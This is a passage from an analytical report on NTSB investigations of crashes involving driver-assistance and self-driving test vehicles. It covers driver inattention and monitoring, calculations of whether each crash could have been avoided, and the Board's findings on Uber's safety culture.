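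The driver told police that he had been following directions to a charging station. He later told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road", though he might have glanced at the navigation screen. Through his lawyer, he declined to speak to the Board. The gaze data contradict his claim to Ford, at least for the final five seconds. The Board found no evidence of fatigue. The one photograph of him shows his left eye apparently closed, his right eye partly open and his head on or near the headrest. This could suggest that he was drowsy, but a single frame can catch a blink, and his gaze was moving between the road and the screen throughout those five seconds.

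In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen for all of the last five seconds and classified her as attentive with high confidence. Its photograph, taken two seconds before impact, shows a dark object with a straight lower edge and curved corners in her left hand, with her thumb wrapped around it. Her forearms were resting on the steering wheel.

Investigators therefore ran the test in Dearborn, where the system recorded the man as watching the road when he was looking at a phone. It did so whether he held the phone upright or sideways at the top of the wheel, but correctly recorded his looks at the top of the dashboard as off the road. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see an object held between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The driver's eyes point in much the same direction whether he is looking at the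 phone or the road.

The test shows that she could have used her phone without getting an alert, but not that she did. The Board described phone use as likely, based on the photograph and her failure to react. Alcohol could also explain why she did not react. A hospital measured 0.126 grams per decilitre in her blood serum about three and a half hours after the crash, and the Board worked back from there:

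1. Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so the Board divided the result by 1.2, which gives 0.105.
2. It assumed that her body had been removing between 0.01 and 0.025 grams per decilitre every hour, or 0.035 to 0.088 over three and a half hours.
3. Adding this back gave an estimated level of 0.14 to 0.19 at the time of the crash.

Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08. The estimate of the driver's concentration assumes that she had already absorbed all the alcohol she drank. That is less certain because she had also used cannabis, which may slow absorption. Even at the low end of the estimate, she could have been looking straight at the stopped cars and still been slow to react.

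### From looking away to "automation complacency"

These records can show that someone looked away, but not why. The Board usually attributes the lapse to automation complacency, meaning that a person stops monitoring an automated system properly, typically because it rarely fails.

To reach this conclusion, the Board first establishes that the person had time to see the hazard and did not respond, then looks for other explanations. At Tempe, investigators reconstructed the operator's previous few days from interviews and from phone and work records, and found that she had enough time to sleep. A police officer trained to recognise drug use examined her at the scene and found no reason to test her, so the Board ruled out impairment without a blood test. Finally, the Board looks for a pattern of inattention, such as the Williston driver's long periods without touching the wheel, and interprets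 it using research on how people monitor machines.

NTSB's Tempe report cites research on how people monitor automation, including studies of simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, along with the Board's own investigation of the grounding of a passenger ship. A central finding is that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so a more reliable system can make its operator less vigilant. Studies of cars have had similar results. NTSB's report on the Ford crashes cites several in which drivers using Level 2 systems looked away from the road for longer, or used phones and other devices more, than when driving manually. One study also found that drivers did this more with a later version of a carmaker's system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with an earlier version.

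But these studies describe what drivers tend to do, and do not prove that automation was the reason in any particular crash. Many people also use phones while driving ordinary cars. A better test would compare the same person's behaviour with automation on and off, or early and late in their use of it. The Uber operator had completed the Tempe route 73 times in autonomous mode. If Uber had kept the video, investigators could have checked whether she looked down more as she got used to the software. The Board's analysis of her actions does not include this kind of comparison.

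Her case also looks more like a decision than a gradual loss of vigilance. She put the phone in the console before leaving the garage, and the show was already streaming when the car reached a public road. The Board called her 26.5-second look a clear example of deliberate distraction, but also concluded that her distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency". Both findings could be true if months of mostly uneventful driving had convinced her that it was safe to watch television. This is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from research on other people.

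The Board has also found overreliance on automation in cases with very different evidence about what the drivers knew. In Williston, it concluded that the driver relied too much on Autopilot and did not understand its limits. In San Antonio, it counted the driver's understanding of BlueCruise as evidence of overreliance, since he had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. In Philadelphia, it could not establish how familiar the driver was with the system, but still attributed her behaviour partly to overreliance. An explanation that fits all three cases is hard to disprove. The Board also contradicted itself in Williston, where it found that the reason for the driver's inattention could not be determined but attributed the inattention to overreliance in its probable cause.

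The inference is strongest in the San Antonio crash, where the driver was looking at the touchscreen again within three seconds of an alert and showed no sign of being drunk or tired. It is weakest in the Philadelphia crash, where alcohol alone might explain why the driver didn't react. But the Board can make a case for better monitoring without being certain about any one driver, because if people using these systems predictably look away, carmakers should design for it.

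### The driver-monitoring recommendations

After Williston, the Board asked six carmakers in Recommendation H-17-42 to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. In 2020, after the Mountain View investigation, it also asked for common standards:

- **H-20-3** asked NHTSA to work with SAE International on performance standards for driver monitoring in Level 2 vehicles. The standards were to minimise disengagement, prevent complacency and allow for foreseeable misuse.
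- **H-20-7** asked SAE International to work with NHTSA on the same standards.
- **H-20-4** asked NHTSA to require all new Level 2 passenger vehicles to meet the standards once they existed.

NHTSA carried out research but had not produced a standard by March 2026. In July 2025 it told the Board that SAE International had shown little interest in helping, and that NHTSA had enough expertise to develop standards alone. In its report on the Ford crashes, the Board closed H-20-3 and H-20-4 as "Acceptable Action/Superseded" because of this research. It closed H-20-7 as "Unacceptable Action/No Response Received".

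Their replacement, H-26-4, asks NHTSA to require monitoring systems in all new Level 2 passenger vehicles, without waiting for a joint standard. At a minimum, the systems must:

- warn drivers about short glances away that add up over a prolonged period;
- distinguish looking at the road from looking at something in front of it, such as a phone;
- give alerts of more than one kind, such as a sound and a visual message, at intervals that keep the time spent looking away to a minimum.

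The first two requirements address the gaps that the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes exposed. The third reflects the Board's criticism that Ford's system did not give its first alert for five seconds. The Board made a similar recommendation to Ford about its new vehicles.

H-26-4 does not specify how long a "prolonged period" is or how soon an alert must come. For its top ratings, Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, already requires an alert after a driver looks away for three seconds, or after repeated glances away add up to 10 seconds within any 30. The 10-second count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two full seconds. None of the San Antonio driver's last three looks at the road was long enough to reset it.

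A system that met H-26-4's requirements could still classify a drunk driver as attentive if her eyes were on the road. The Board therefore repeated recommendation H-22-22, in which it asked NHTSA to require new vehicles to have technology that can detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving.

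## Calculating whether a crash could have been avoided

Once investigators know what the software detected and what the driver was doing, they can calculate whether either had enough time and distance to prevent the crash. The physics is simple, but the result depends heavily on the moment from which they start measuring.

### The method

The calculation has four steps:

1. Fix the moment when a driver could see the hazard, or when the sensors detected it, and find how far away it was.
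2. Work out how far the car travels before braking starts, which is its speed multiplied by the reaction time.
3. Add the braking distance, v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration.
4. Compare the total with the distance available. If the total is longer, the car hits the hazard at a speed of √(v² − 2ad), where d is the distance left when braking starts.

Braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 0.9 g, a hard stop on a dry road, a car needs about 75 feet to brake to a halt from 45 mph and about 187 feet from 71 mph.

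Reaction time depends on the driver's attention. In the Horrey and Wickens simulator study, which the NTSB cites, drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after a long glance away from the road, and 1.5 seconds after a glance shorter than 1.1 seconds.

Braking can also prevent a crash without stopping the car. If a person or vehicle is crossing the road, the car only has to arrive late enough for them to get clear.

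### Braking by Uber's software at Tempe

The figures in this part are not the Board's. They are fresh arithmetic based on the speeds in its timeline of the crash.

When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from Elaine Herzberg. Uber's software could brake at no more than 7 m/s². At that rate the car would have needed 19.3² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 27 metres, to stop. Even if the brakes had reached that limit instantly, the car would have hit her at about 17 mph.

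Braking also had to build up within Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³. With that limit, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph. It was already slowing gently for a planned turn, and counting that would lower the figure to about 32 mph.

| Braking starts | Speed (mph) | Distance left (metres) | How the car brakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 seconds before impact | 44.6 | 50 | Within both of Uber's limits | Stops after 42 metres |
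| 1.2 seconds before impact | 43.2 | 22 | Instantly at 0.92 g, the average in police tests | Stops after 21 metres |
| 1.2 seconds before impact | 43.2 | 22 | Instantly at 7 m/s² | Hits her at about 17 mph |
| 1.2 seconds before impact | 43.2 | 22 | Within both of Uber's limits | Hits her at about 35 mph |
| 0.2 seconds before impact | 40.5 | 3.5 | Instantly at 0.92 g | Hits her at about 36 mph |
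| As recorded | | | | Hit her at 39 mph |

The second row suggests that the car could just have stopped in time by braking with all its available grip. But brakes take time to reach full force, and a lag of only 0.2 seconds would have used up nearly 4 metres and led to an impact at about 14 mph. By the time the software recognised the emergency, braking could have made the crash much less severe but probably could not have prevented it.

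Either the one-second delay before braking or the jerk limit would have been enough to lose most of this last chance. With only the jerk limit, the impact speed would still have been above 30 mph, and with only the delay, too little road would have been left for braking to make much difference.

The software could have stopped the car in time, within both limits, if it had started braking 2.6 seconds before impact, or even as late as about 2.2 seconds. At that point it had classified Herzberg as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the next lane. A better prediction about one second sooner would therefore have helped more than stronger brakes.

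### What an attentive operator could have done

Jenkins (2018), in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car*, reported the first official view of the crash. The day after it happened, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said it would have been "difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode", whether a computer or a person was driving. Citing video from the car, she said Herzberg had come "from the shadows right into the roadway".

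Herzberg appears on the video only about 2 seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see considerably further than the video suggests. Police tested visibility on 22 March. An officer of similar height to Herzberg, in similar dark clothes, held a bicycle at points along her likely path while another officer drove the Volvo towards the site at 5 mph. The driver could see the officer at the edge of the road from 637 feet away. That is close to the maximum distance for any driver, since this one was moving slowly and knew that someone was there.

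The NTSB also checked for obstructions and found that the operator would have had a clear view of Herzberg from 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was 350 feet away, until the car hit her. But the car was still coming out of a curve at first, and research shows that drivers in a curve do not usually look outside their own lane, so even a good driver might not have noticed her at once. The Board therefore also considered the moment when the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact and 243 feet from Herzberg.

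The Volvo would have taken 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph, braking at 0.92 g. The Board calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight section of road, or within 3.5 seconds of the software first detecting Herzberg. It concluded that the operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

These limits look too strict. They appear to come from subtracting the stopping time from the time to impact, but a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in the same time. The Volvo needed about 70 feet to stop, which it would cover in 1.1 seconds at 44 mph. An attentive driver therefore had about 2.7 seconds from the start of the straight to begin braking, or 4.3 seconds from the first detection. The corrected figures strengthen the Board's conclusion, since a driver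 who noticed Herzberg at the start of the straight and took 2 seconds to react would have stopped more than 40 feet short of her.

Tempe police reached the same conclusion using a much shorter sight distance. They estimated that 85 percent of motorists could have seen Herzberg from 143 feet away, according to Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash ‘Avoidable,’ Driver’s Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck*. They calculated that braking would have given her another 0.57 seconds, enough to walk 2.64 feet, and she needed only 2.1 feet to clear the car.

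The police calculation is sensitive to the car's speed. Its result fits a car travelling at 40 mph, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 0.92 g, but the log shows that the car was travelling at more than 44 mph when it was 143 feet away. At that speed, a driver with the same reaction time and braking would have given Herzberg less than 0.2 seconds more to get clear and hit her at about 27 mph. ABC10 and Heavy Duty Trucking reported another police estimate, that the operator could have stopped 42 or 43 feet short of Herzberg. To do that from 143 feet away, even at 40 mph, she would have had to react in about 0.7 seconds, half the average reaction time of the quicker drivers in the simulator study.

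Whether the operator could have prevented the crash depends on how soon she would have noticed Herzberg. The Board's longer distance is more plausible because her job was to watch the road and Uber had trained her to look out for jaywalkers. Even from 143 feet, braking would have cut the impact speed by about 12 mph. This is consistent with the Board's conclusion that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

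The Board also found that Herzberg could have seen the car's headlights from 350 feet away, though the video shows her looking towards the car only about a second before impact.

### Simulations by Volvo and Uber

Volvo simulated how its own collision-avoidance system, which Uber had switched off, would have responded. It modelled 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, each in a straight line at a constant speed, with a range of speeds and angles based on the video. The simulated system detected that she was on a collision course when she was 50 metres away. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before.

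With no response from the driver, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 versions because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The warning alone would probably not have prevented the crash. If the operator had taken 2 seconds to react to it, she would have started braking half a second before impact and hit Herzberg at about 30 mph.

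Volvo had an interest in showing that its production car would have done better than Uber's, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. This is a large assumption because Uber's sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but Uber's software failed to recognise what she was. Volvo's model left out most of the ways a real system could make a similar mistake.

The result also looks optimistic given the system's specifications. The system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. The car was travelling at almost 44 mph when the simulated braking began, so an impact at less than 10 mph would require a reduction of more than 33 mph.

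Two outside organisations provided better evidence. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the Tempe crash towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a test track. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP had found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided an adult dummy crossing its path when the car was travelling at up to 37 mph. The Board concluded that Volvo's system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

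Uber reported that the September 2018 version of its software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian in a rerun of the crash data, also predicted that she would cross the car's path. According to Uber, with this version the car would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact and avoided her.

The claim about braking is easy to accept, because four seconds before impact the car had about 75 metres left and could have stopped in 42 metres even within the old limits. The claim about recognition and prediction is doubtful, because Uber's engineers already knew this crash. A more convincing test would use recordings the engineers had not used to develop the software, showing other people crossing away from crosswalks.

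### Sight distance at highway speed

For the crashes at Williston, San Antonio and Philadelphia, the Board calculated how far ahead a driver could see along the road. The last column of the table is this report's own calculation, which assumes a 2-second reaction time and braking at 0.9 g.

| Crash | Speed (mph) | Longest clear view (feet) | Distance needed to react and stop (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
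| Williston | 74 | 1,132 | 420 |
| San Antonio | 74.7 | 1,300 | 425 |
| Philadelphia | 71 | 524 | 395 |
| Philadelphia, at the posted limit | 45 | 524 | 205 |

By these figures, an attentive driver could have stopped in every case. However, sight distance measures only how far a driver can see along the road, and the hazard may have appeared or become recognisable when the vehicle was already closer.

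At Williston, the road west of the junction rises to a crest, and NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. However, a witness behind the lorry saw the Tesla come over the crest before the lorry began to turn, so at first the Tesla driver would have seen only a lorry waiting or slowing in its turning lane. NHTSA more cautiously estimated that the lorry was visible for at least seven seconds. Reacting and stopping would have taken about as much road as the Tesla covered in four seconds, so even this estimate leaves about three seconds to spare.

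The Tesla driver might have avoided the crash without stopping. The car hit the lorry about 45 feet behind the lorry's front end, with about 26 feet of trailer still to pass. If the lorry was moving at 10 mph, the trailer would have cleared the car's path in less than two seconds. The Board concluded that either driver had time to prevent the crash.

In San Antonio, the stopped Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. The road was lit, and at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. But according to the NTSB, the main sign that it was stationary would have been its growing size in the driver's view, which is hard to notice from far away. The Honda would have looked twice as big after the first six seconds and twice as big again three seconds later. By then it was 325 feet away, and a driver who took 2 seconds to react would have had to realise earlier that it was not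 moving to stop in time.

Another driver, travelling ahead of the Ford at about 65 to 70 mph, came upon the Honda suddenly and escaped by changing lanes. This is strong evidence that a driver could avoid the Honda, because she faced the same hazard in the same light without knowing it was there. The Board also used her account to check whether her car had hidden the Honda from the Ford. She estimated that the crash, which she saw in her mirror, happened 5 to 15 seconds after her lane change, so the Board concluded that the Ford had not been directly behind her.

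Investigators could not rule out that the Philadelphia crash was avoidable. With nothing in the way, the Ford driver could have seen the stopped cars from 524 feet away, which would have given her about 5 seconds at her speed or 7.9 seconds at the 45 mph limit. But a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her may have blocked her view until it swerved around the stopped cars, and investigators did not know exactly when it did so. It was in the next lane by 2 seconds before impact, so in the worst case she could first see the stopped Hyundai Elantra from about 209 feet away.

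At 71 mph, a driver who took 2 seconds to react would have hit the car at full speed before braking. At 45 mph, the same driver would have stopped a few feet short of it. The Board found that the Ford driver had "adequate opportunity" to respond, and listed speeding among the reasons she did not. That finding is convincing for a driver at the speed limit, but at 71 mph it depends on when the Genesis moved, which is unknown.

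Automatic braking has less distance in which to slow the car, because it normally acts only when a collision is close. At 74 mph, full braking that starts 146 feet from a stopped car, about 1.3 seconds away, still ends in an impact at about 39 mph. That would remove more than 70 percent of the car's kinetic energy, which could decide whether someone survives. In Philadelphia, the system first recorded the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 49 feet. Even if it had braked fully then, the Ford would still have hit the car at more than 60 mph. Braking sooner after detecting the car would therefore have achieved little, and only earlier detection could have helped.

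### The damaged barrier at Mountain View

Investigators can also ask whether a crash had to be so severe. At Mountain View, they could compare the Tesla's crash with an unusually similar one 11 days earlier, in which another car crushed the same barrier's attenuator, a device that telescopes to slow a car gradually. The attenuator was still crushed when the Tesla hit it.

NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019) describes the earlier crash, in which a Toyota Prius entered the same gore on the night of 12 March 2018 and hit the working attenuator at more than 75 mph. The driver survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the inner lining of his aorta. The Tesla hit the collapsed attenuator at about 71 mph, and Walter Huang died of blunt-force injuries.

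The Prius was going faster, but its event data recorder showed that its driver experienced much lower forces because the attenuator gave the car longer to slow down. By the braking formula, a car that stops from 71 mph over 20 feet decelerates at an average of about 8 g, compared with about 34 g if it stops over 5 feet. These distances are illustrations, not measurements from the two crashes.

Tesla had made a similar argument within days of the crash. ABC7 News' *Tesla claims missing safety barrier played role in deadly crash* reported the company's statement that it had never seen this much damage to a Model X in any other crash. Tesla had an interest in blaming the barrier, but the NTSB agreed that the damaged attenuator had contributed to the severity of Huang's injuries.

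The comparison does not prove that Huang would have survived. The Tesla was much heavier than the Prius, so a working attenuator would have had more energy to absorb, and the drivers' bodies and exact angles of impact also differed. But the attenuator's history supports the Board's view. In the three years before Huang's crash, vehicles hit it at least five times. One of those crashes, in November 2015, was fatal, and it also happened while the attenuator was not working, more than 45 days after an earlier collision had damaged it.

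The state could have replaced the damaged attenuator before Huang's crash. California's transport department, Caltrans, aimed to replace damaged attenuators within a week, but the highway patrol never reported the Prius crash to it. Caltrans workers found the damage on 20 March and put out cones and barricades, and Caltrans replaced the attenuator on 26 March. If the patrol had reported the damage on the night of the Prius crash and Caltrans had met its one-week target, a working attenuator would have been in place four days before Huang's crash.

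## The finding of inadequate safety culture at Uber

The Uber operator could probably have prevented the Tempe crash by watching the road, but much of the Board's analysis is about her employer. According to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), the Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, opened the November 2019 meeting on the crash by calling the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", an ineffective safety culture.

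The Board reasoned that people who monitor reliable automation tend to stop watching it, so Uber should have expected some of its operators to look away. The company therefore needed a way to detect inattention, and other safeguards in case that failed. Investigators found that Uber had removed some of these safeguards and seldom used others. The Board attributed these choices to an inadequate safety culture across the self-driving unit.

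### What the Board means by safety culture

The NTSB's Tempe report defines safety culture as the individual and group values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies that reflect how an organisation manages safety. It acknowledges that there is no single definition.

A safety management system is more concrete. It is a set of procedures for controlling risk across an organisation, and the Board uses the four components that the Federal Aviation Administration promotes. It found shortcomings at Uber in all of them:

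| Component | Purpose | What the Board found at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets out methods, processes and responsibilities | No safety plan, and patchy use of the policies it had |
| Safety risk management | Decides when the company needs new or better controls | Too few backup safeguards for testing unfinished software on public roads |
| Safety assurance | Keeps checking that the controls work and looks for new risks | Little supervision of operators, despite having the tools for it |
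| Safety promotion | Builds a safety culture through training and communication | Poor communication of some policies to staff |

The Board treated these gaps as evidence of a poor safety culture. French and Steel, Britain's chief rail accident inspector and a colleague, were more cautious in *The investigation of safety management systems, and safety culture*, writing that deficiencies in a safety management system "may indicate" wider problems in the organisation.

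### A large test programme without a safety plan

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees. Its Tempe centre alone had 40 test cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors. But the unit had no operational safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations assessed those risks in addition to his other duties, and he had no experience in safety management.

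The unit also had no formal safety plan. According to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's company-wide "norms" guided safety instead. They included "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets."

According to the same factual report, the unit had a technical System Safety team. The Board's final report does not describe what this team had done about the software's known limits.

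Uber knew about at least one of the hazards, since it trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians, including jaywalkers. The Board concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk that its software would fail to handle jaywalkers.

The evidence on drug testing has little to do with the crash itself. Uber's policy required drug tests before employment, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after a crash. The factual report shows that the company had tested some recruits who started in or before May 2017, although IEEE Spectrum reported that it had never tested anyone. The Tempe operator began training in June 2017, and Uber never tested her. Her supervisor came to the scene after the crash and could have asked her to take a test, but neither he nor any other manager did.

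Uber also had no fatigue policy beyond a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without being disciplined. The Board ruled out impairment and fatigue as factors in the crash, but these lapses show that the company did not apply rules it had written. That failure matters more in the case of phones.

### Cameras that supervisors seldom used

Uber banned operators from using hand-held phones while driving. The Board criticised the company for putting the ban in a larger policy booklet instead of having operators sign it separately. This criticism is weak because the operator's trainers had covered the ban in her first week, she had signed an agreement to follow the company's driver policies, and posters by the drivers' lounge in Tempe repeated the ban.

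The stronger criticism is about enforcement. Each car had a camera facing the operator, and Uber said that managers spot-checked the video at random, but it could not document how often. It told investigators that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of this operator before the crash. Uber had given her a bonus for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

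Even these few checks showed that phone use was a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Its disciplinary rules classed physical phone use while operating a test car as a "critical" violation, punishable by dismissal. Uber dismissed nine of the 18 and gave the other nine remedial training.

More checking of operators would have been practical. Uber had about 16 operators for each supervisor in Tempe, so watching an hour of video from each operator every month would have taken a supervisor about 16 hours a month. Sampling shorter clips would have taken less time.

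### Removing safeguards one at a time

Whenever Uber's software was driving, it switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking to avoid radar interference and conflicting brake commands. Both Volvo systems worked normally when a person drove. Volvo had enabled Uber to set up the test cars this way.

No federal rule prevented this, because neither system was required. The Board accepted that Uber was responding to technical difficulties, but found that it had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Volvo's system could brake to soften a collision it could not prevent, whereas Uber's software did not brake hard in that situation. The Board noted that Uber's software was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the system it replaced.

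According to the Board, how much this mattered depended on the remaining safeguards, including a second person in the car. Until autumn 2017, the person in the driver's seat watched the road while a colleague in the passenger seat followed the car's path on a laptop and noted unusual events. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to one person.

Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for one person, which let it run more test cars. The Board agreed that the tablet simplified the task. But the operator now had to look away from the road, however briefly, to use it, and had nobody beside her to notice a hazard or remind her of her job. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

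Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg saw the same complacency in Uber's managers as in its operator. In his statement on the crash, he argued that Uber had dropped the second person because "everything was going so well". Uber gave a different reason, but his interpretation fits a company that had tested for months without a serious crash.

Each of these decisions had a plausible reason. Switching off Volvo's system avoided conflicting commands, delaying the software's braking reduced false alarms, and using one operator put more cars on the road. Together, the decisions left the safety of a test car almost entirely to one person, whose attention Uber seldom checked. A proper risk assessment would have considered them together, but the Board found that Uber had no adequate process for doing so.

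### The 37 earlier crashes and incidents

Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. The Board's report gives this figure for the unit's test cars in general, and Uber was testing in five places, although IEEE Spectrum attributed the crashes and incidents to the 40 cars in Tempe.

| What happened | Number |
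|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the test car from behind | 25 |
| Another vehicle sideswiped the test car | 8 |
| The test car hit something | 2 |
| A passing pedestrian vandalised the stopped test car | 2 |

The test car hit something in two cases. In one, it struck a bent bollard that stuck out of the bicycle lane into the car's lane. In the other, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. No test car had hit a pedestrian, so the list gave Uber little direct warning of what happened at Tempe. The bollard crash was the most similar to Tempe, since the software also had to deal with something partly in the car's lane.

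The 37 cases are not enough to judge whether Uber's test cars were safe. In most of them another driver ran into the test car, but a car that brakes unexpectedly is more likely to be hit from behind, and the Board's report does not describe how the test cars were moving at the time. The report also does not give the miles driven, which are needed to compare the cars with human drivers.

The list also leaves out occasions when an operator prevented a crash. Operators could label a takeover "Critical" on the tablet if the situation was potentially hazardous. A count of those labels would be a better guide to how often operators had to step in to avoid danger, but the Board's report does not include one. The report also does not use the 37 cases in its analysis of safety culture.

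### A manager's warning five days before the crash

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit's testing operations, emailed its head, Eric Meyhofer, and six other executives and lawyers. According to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*, which published the email that December, he warned that the software was dangerous and that operators lacked proper training and could keep their jobs after repeated mistakes.

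Fortune (2018) quoted an Uber manager's call for "a culture rooted in safety". Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme* reported his complaint that the company had not properly investigated near misses. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that he also proposed putting a second person back in each car.

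Miller's figures look much worse than Uber's records. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quoted him as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". That would be about 14 cases in a month, compared with an average of about two a month for the 37 cases Uber recorded. The Week's *Uber was warned of driverless car dangers before fatal crash* also reported his claim that the cars were "hitting things nearly every 15,000 miles". The two sets of figures may be compatible, because Uber's list covered only cars in autonomous mode, and Miller blamed operators as well as the technology for the damage.

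The published email is good evidence of what Miller told his superiors, but it doesn't prove he was right. Although the Board's report doesn't mention the email, its findings on supervision and the second operator support two of his main points. The email shows that someone inside the unit saw these weaknesses before anyone died, even though five days was very little time to act on it.

### Did culture cause the crash?

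Barry Strauch, who worked at the NTSB but was writing in a personal capacity, had examined how investigators could answer such a question. In *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?*, Strauch (2015) noted that few studies link safety culture to the safety of operations. One of the few found that US nuclear plants with better staff survey results had somewhat fewer problems, such as unplanned shutdowns. But surveys can miss a great deal. One taken on an offshore drilling platform before an accident did not detect problems that emerged afterwards.

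Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, in *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, also found little evidence in earlier research that such assessments predict how accident-prone an organisation is. Surveying staff after a crash has another problem, because everyone already knows what went wrong. RAIB, Britain's rail accident investigator, advises treating such surveys with care in its presentation *Investigating safety culture*, and warns that a bad outcome is not always evidence of a poor culture.

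Strauch's solution was to examine a company's actions and decisions, identify its errors, and explain how each one led to the accident. Investigators can then make inferences about its culture. The Board did something close to this at Tempe, and there is a strong case that some of Uber's errors contributed to the crash. A colleague in the passenger seat could have seen the operator's phone and might have seen Elaine Herzberg. It is less certain that regular video checks would have prevented the crash. They could have caught the operator only if she had watched programmes on earlier trips, which investigators did not establish, although knowing that supervisors checked might have deterred her.

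It is harder to prove that an inadequate safety culture caused these decisions. The Board listed weak supervision and poor risk assessment as signs of such a culture, then described them as a consequence of it. Without separate evidence of what people at Uber believed or valued, "culture" is mostly a name for the pattern of decisions. Inexperience could also explain much of that pattern, since the unit was less than three years old when it switched to one operator per car, and its acting safety manager had no background in safety.

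Commercial priorities are another possible explanation, and may be part of what the Board meant by culture. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quoted Sumwalt as saying that Uber "did not make safety the top priority". The best support for this is Uber's statement that using one operator allowed it to run more cars. The Board did not compare Uber with other developers, which would have helped to show whether Uber was unusual. The evidence shows that Uber's decisions made the crash more likely, but it is less conclusive about the attitudes behind them.

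### What Uber changed and what became of the unit

Uber commissioned an outside review after the crash and reorganised the unit. It created a separate safety department under a new head with long experience in safety management, and hired a specialist in aviation safety to run operational safety. It also moved the operational safety and training teams out of the operations department, so they no longer reported to the people running the tests.

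When testing resumed in December 2018, each car again carried two people. A new camera system chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from 10 hours to four per shift, with a compulsory break after two. It began to carry out its drug tests consistently and had staff sign the phone policy separately. Any employee could now use a formal channel to report a safety concern, as Miller had done by email, and ask for testing to stop.

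The Board concluded that the changes to supervision and the plan for a safety management system begin to address the deficiencies. Uber had told investigators in May 2019 that the full system would take four to five years, so the Board recommended (H-19-52) that the unit finish it, with all four components. On 11 December, the Board sent the recommendation to Meyhofer, who had received Miller's warning and was still in charge, and asked for a response within 90 days (NTSB, 2019).

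A complete safety management system would not have guaranteed safe testing. Strauch describes a ship that hit a highway bridge even though its operating company exceeded the legal requirements in several ways and audits of its safety management system had found only minor faults. Uber's new system would have been properly tested only once the cars left their one-mile, 25 mph loop in Pittsburgh and returned to faster roads. Uber did not keep the self-driving unit long enough to complete the plan. In December 2020, a year after the Board's letter, it agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

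## Assigning probable cause and contributing factors

The Board devoted much of its Tempe report to Uber's management, but it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed the company's failings as contributing factors. In other crashes it ranked the driver, the software and the authorities differently, and it does not explain in its reports how it decides the ranking.

### Findings, causes and contributors

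A Board report ends with numbered findings, followed by a short statement of probable cause. The findings are the Board's conclusions from the evidence, including factors it has ruled out. At Tempe, for example, the first of the 19 findings was that the operator's experience and the car's mechanical condition had played no part, and the second was that the emergency response was adequate.

According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* (2002), a staff guide to major air crash investigations, staff write a conclusion on every issue they analyse, even one that turned out not to matter, and usually follow a conclusion about a safety problem with a recommendation. They agree on the "thrust of the probable cause" at a planning meeting, though early drafts may omit the probable cause statement. The Board has five seats, according to NTSB (2024), but only three Members signed the Tempe report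 and four signed the report on the Ford crashes.

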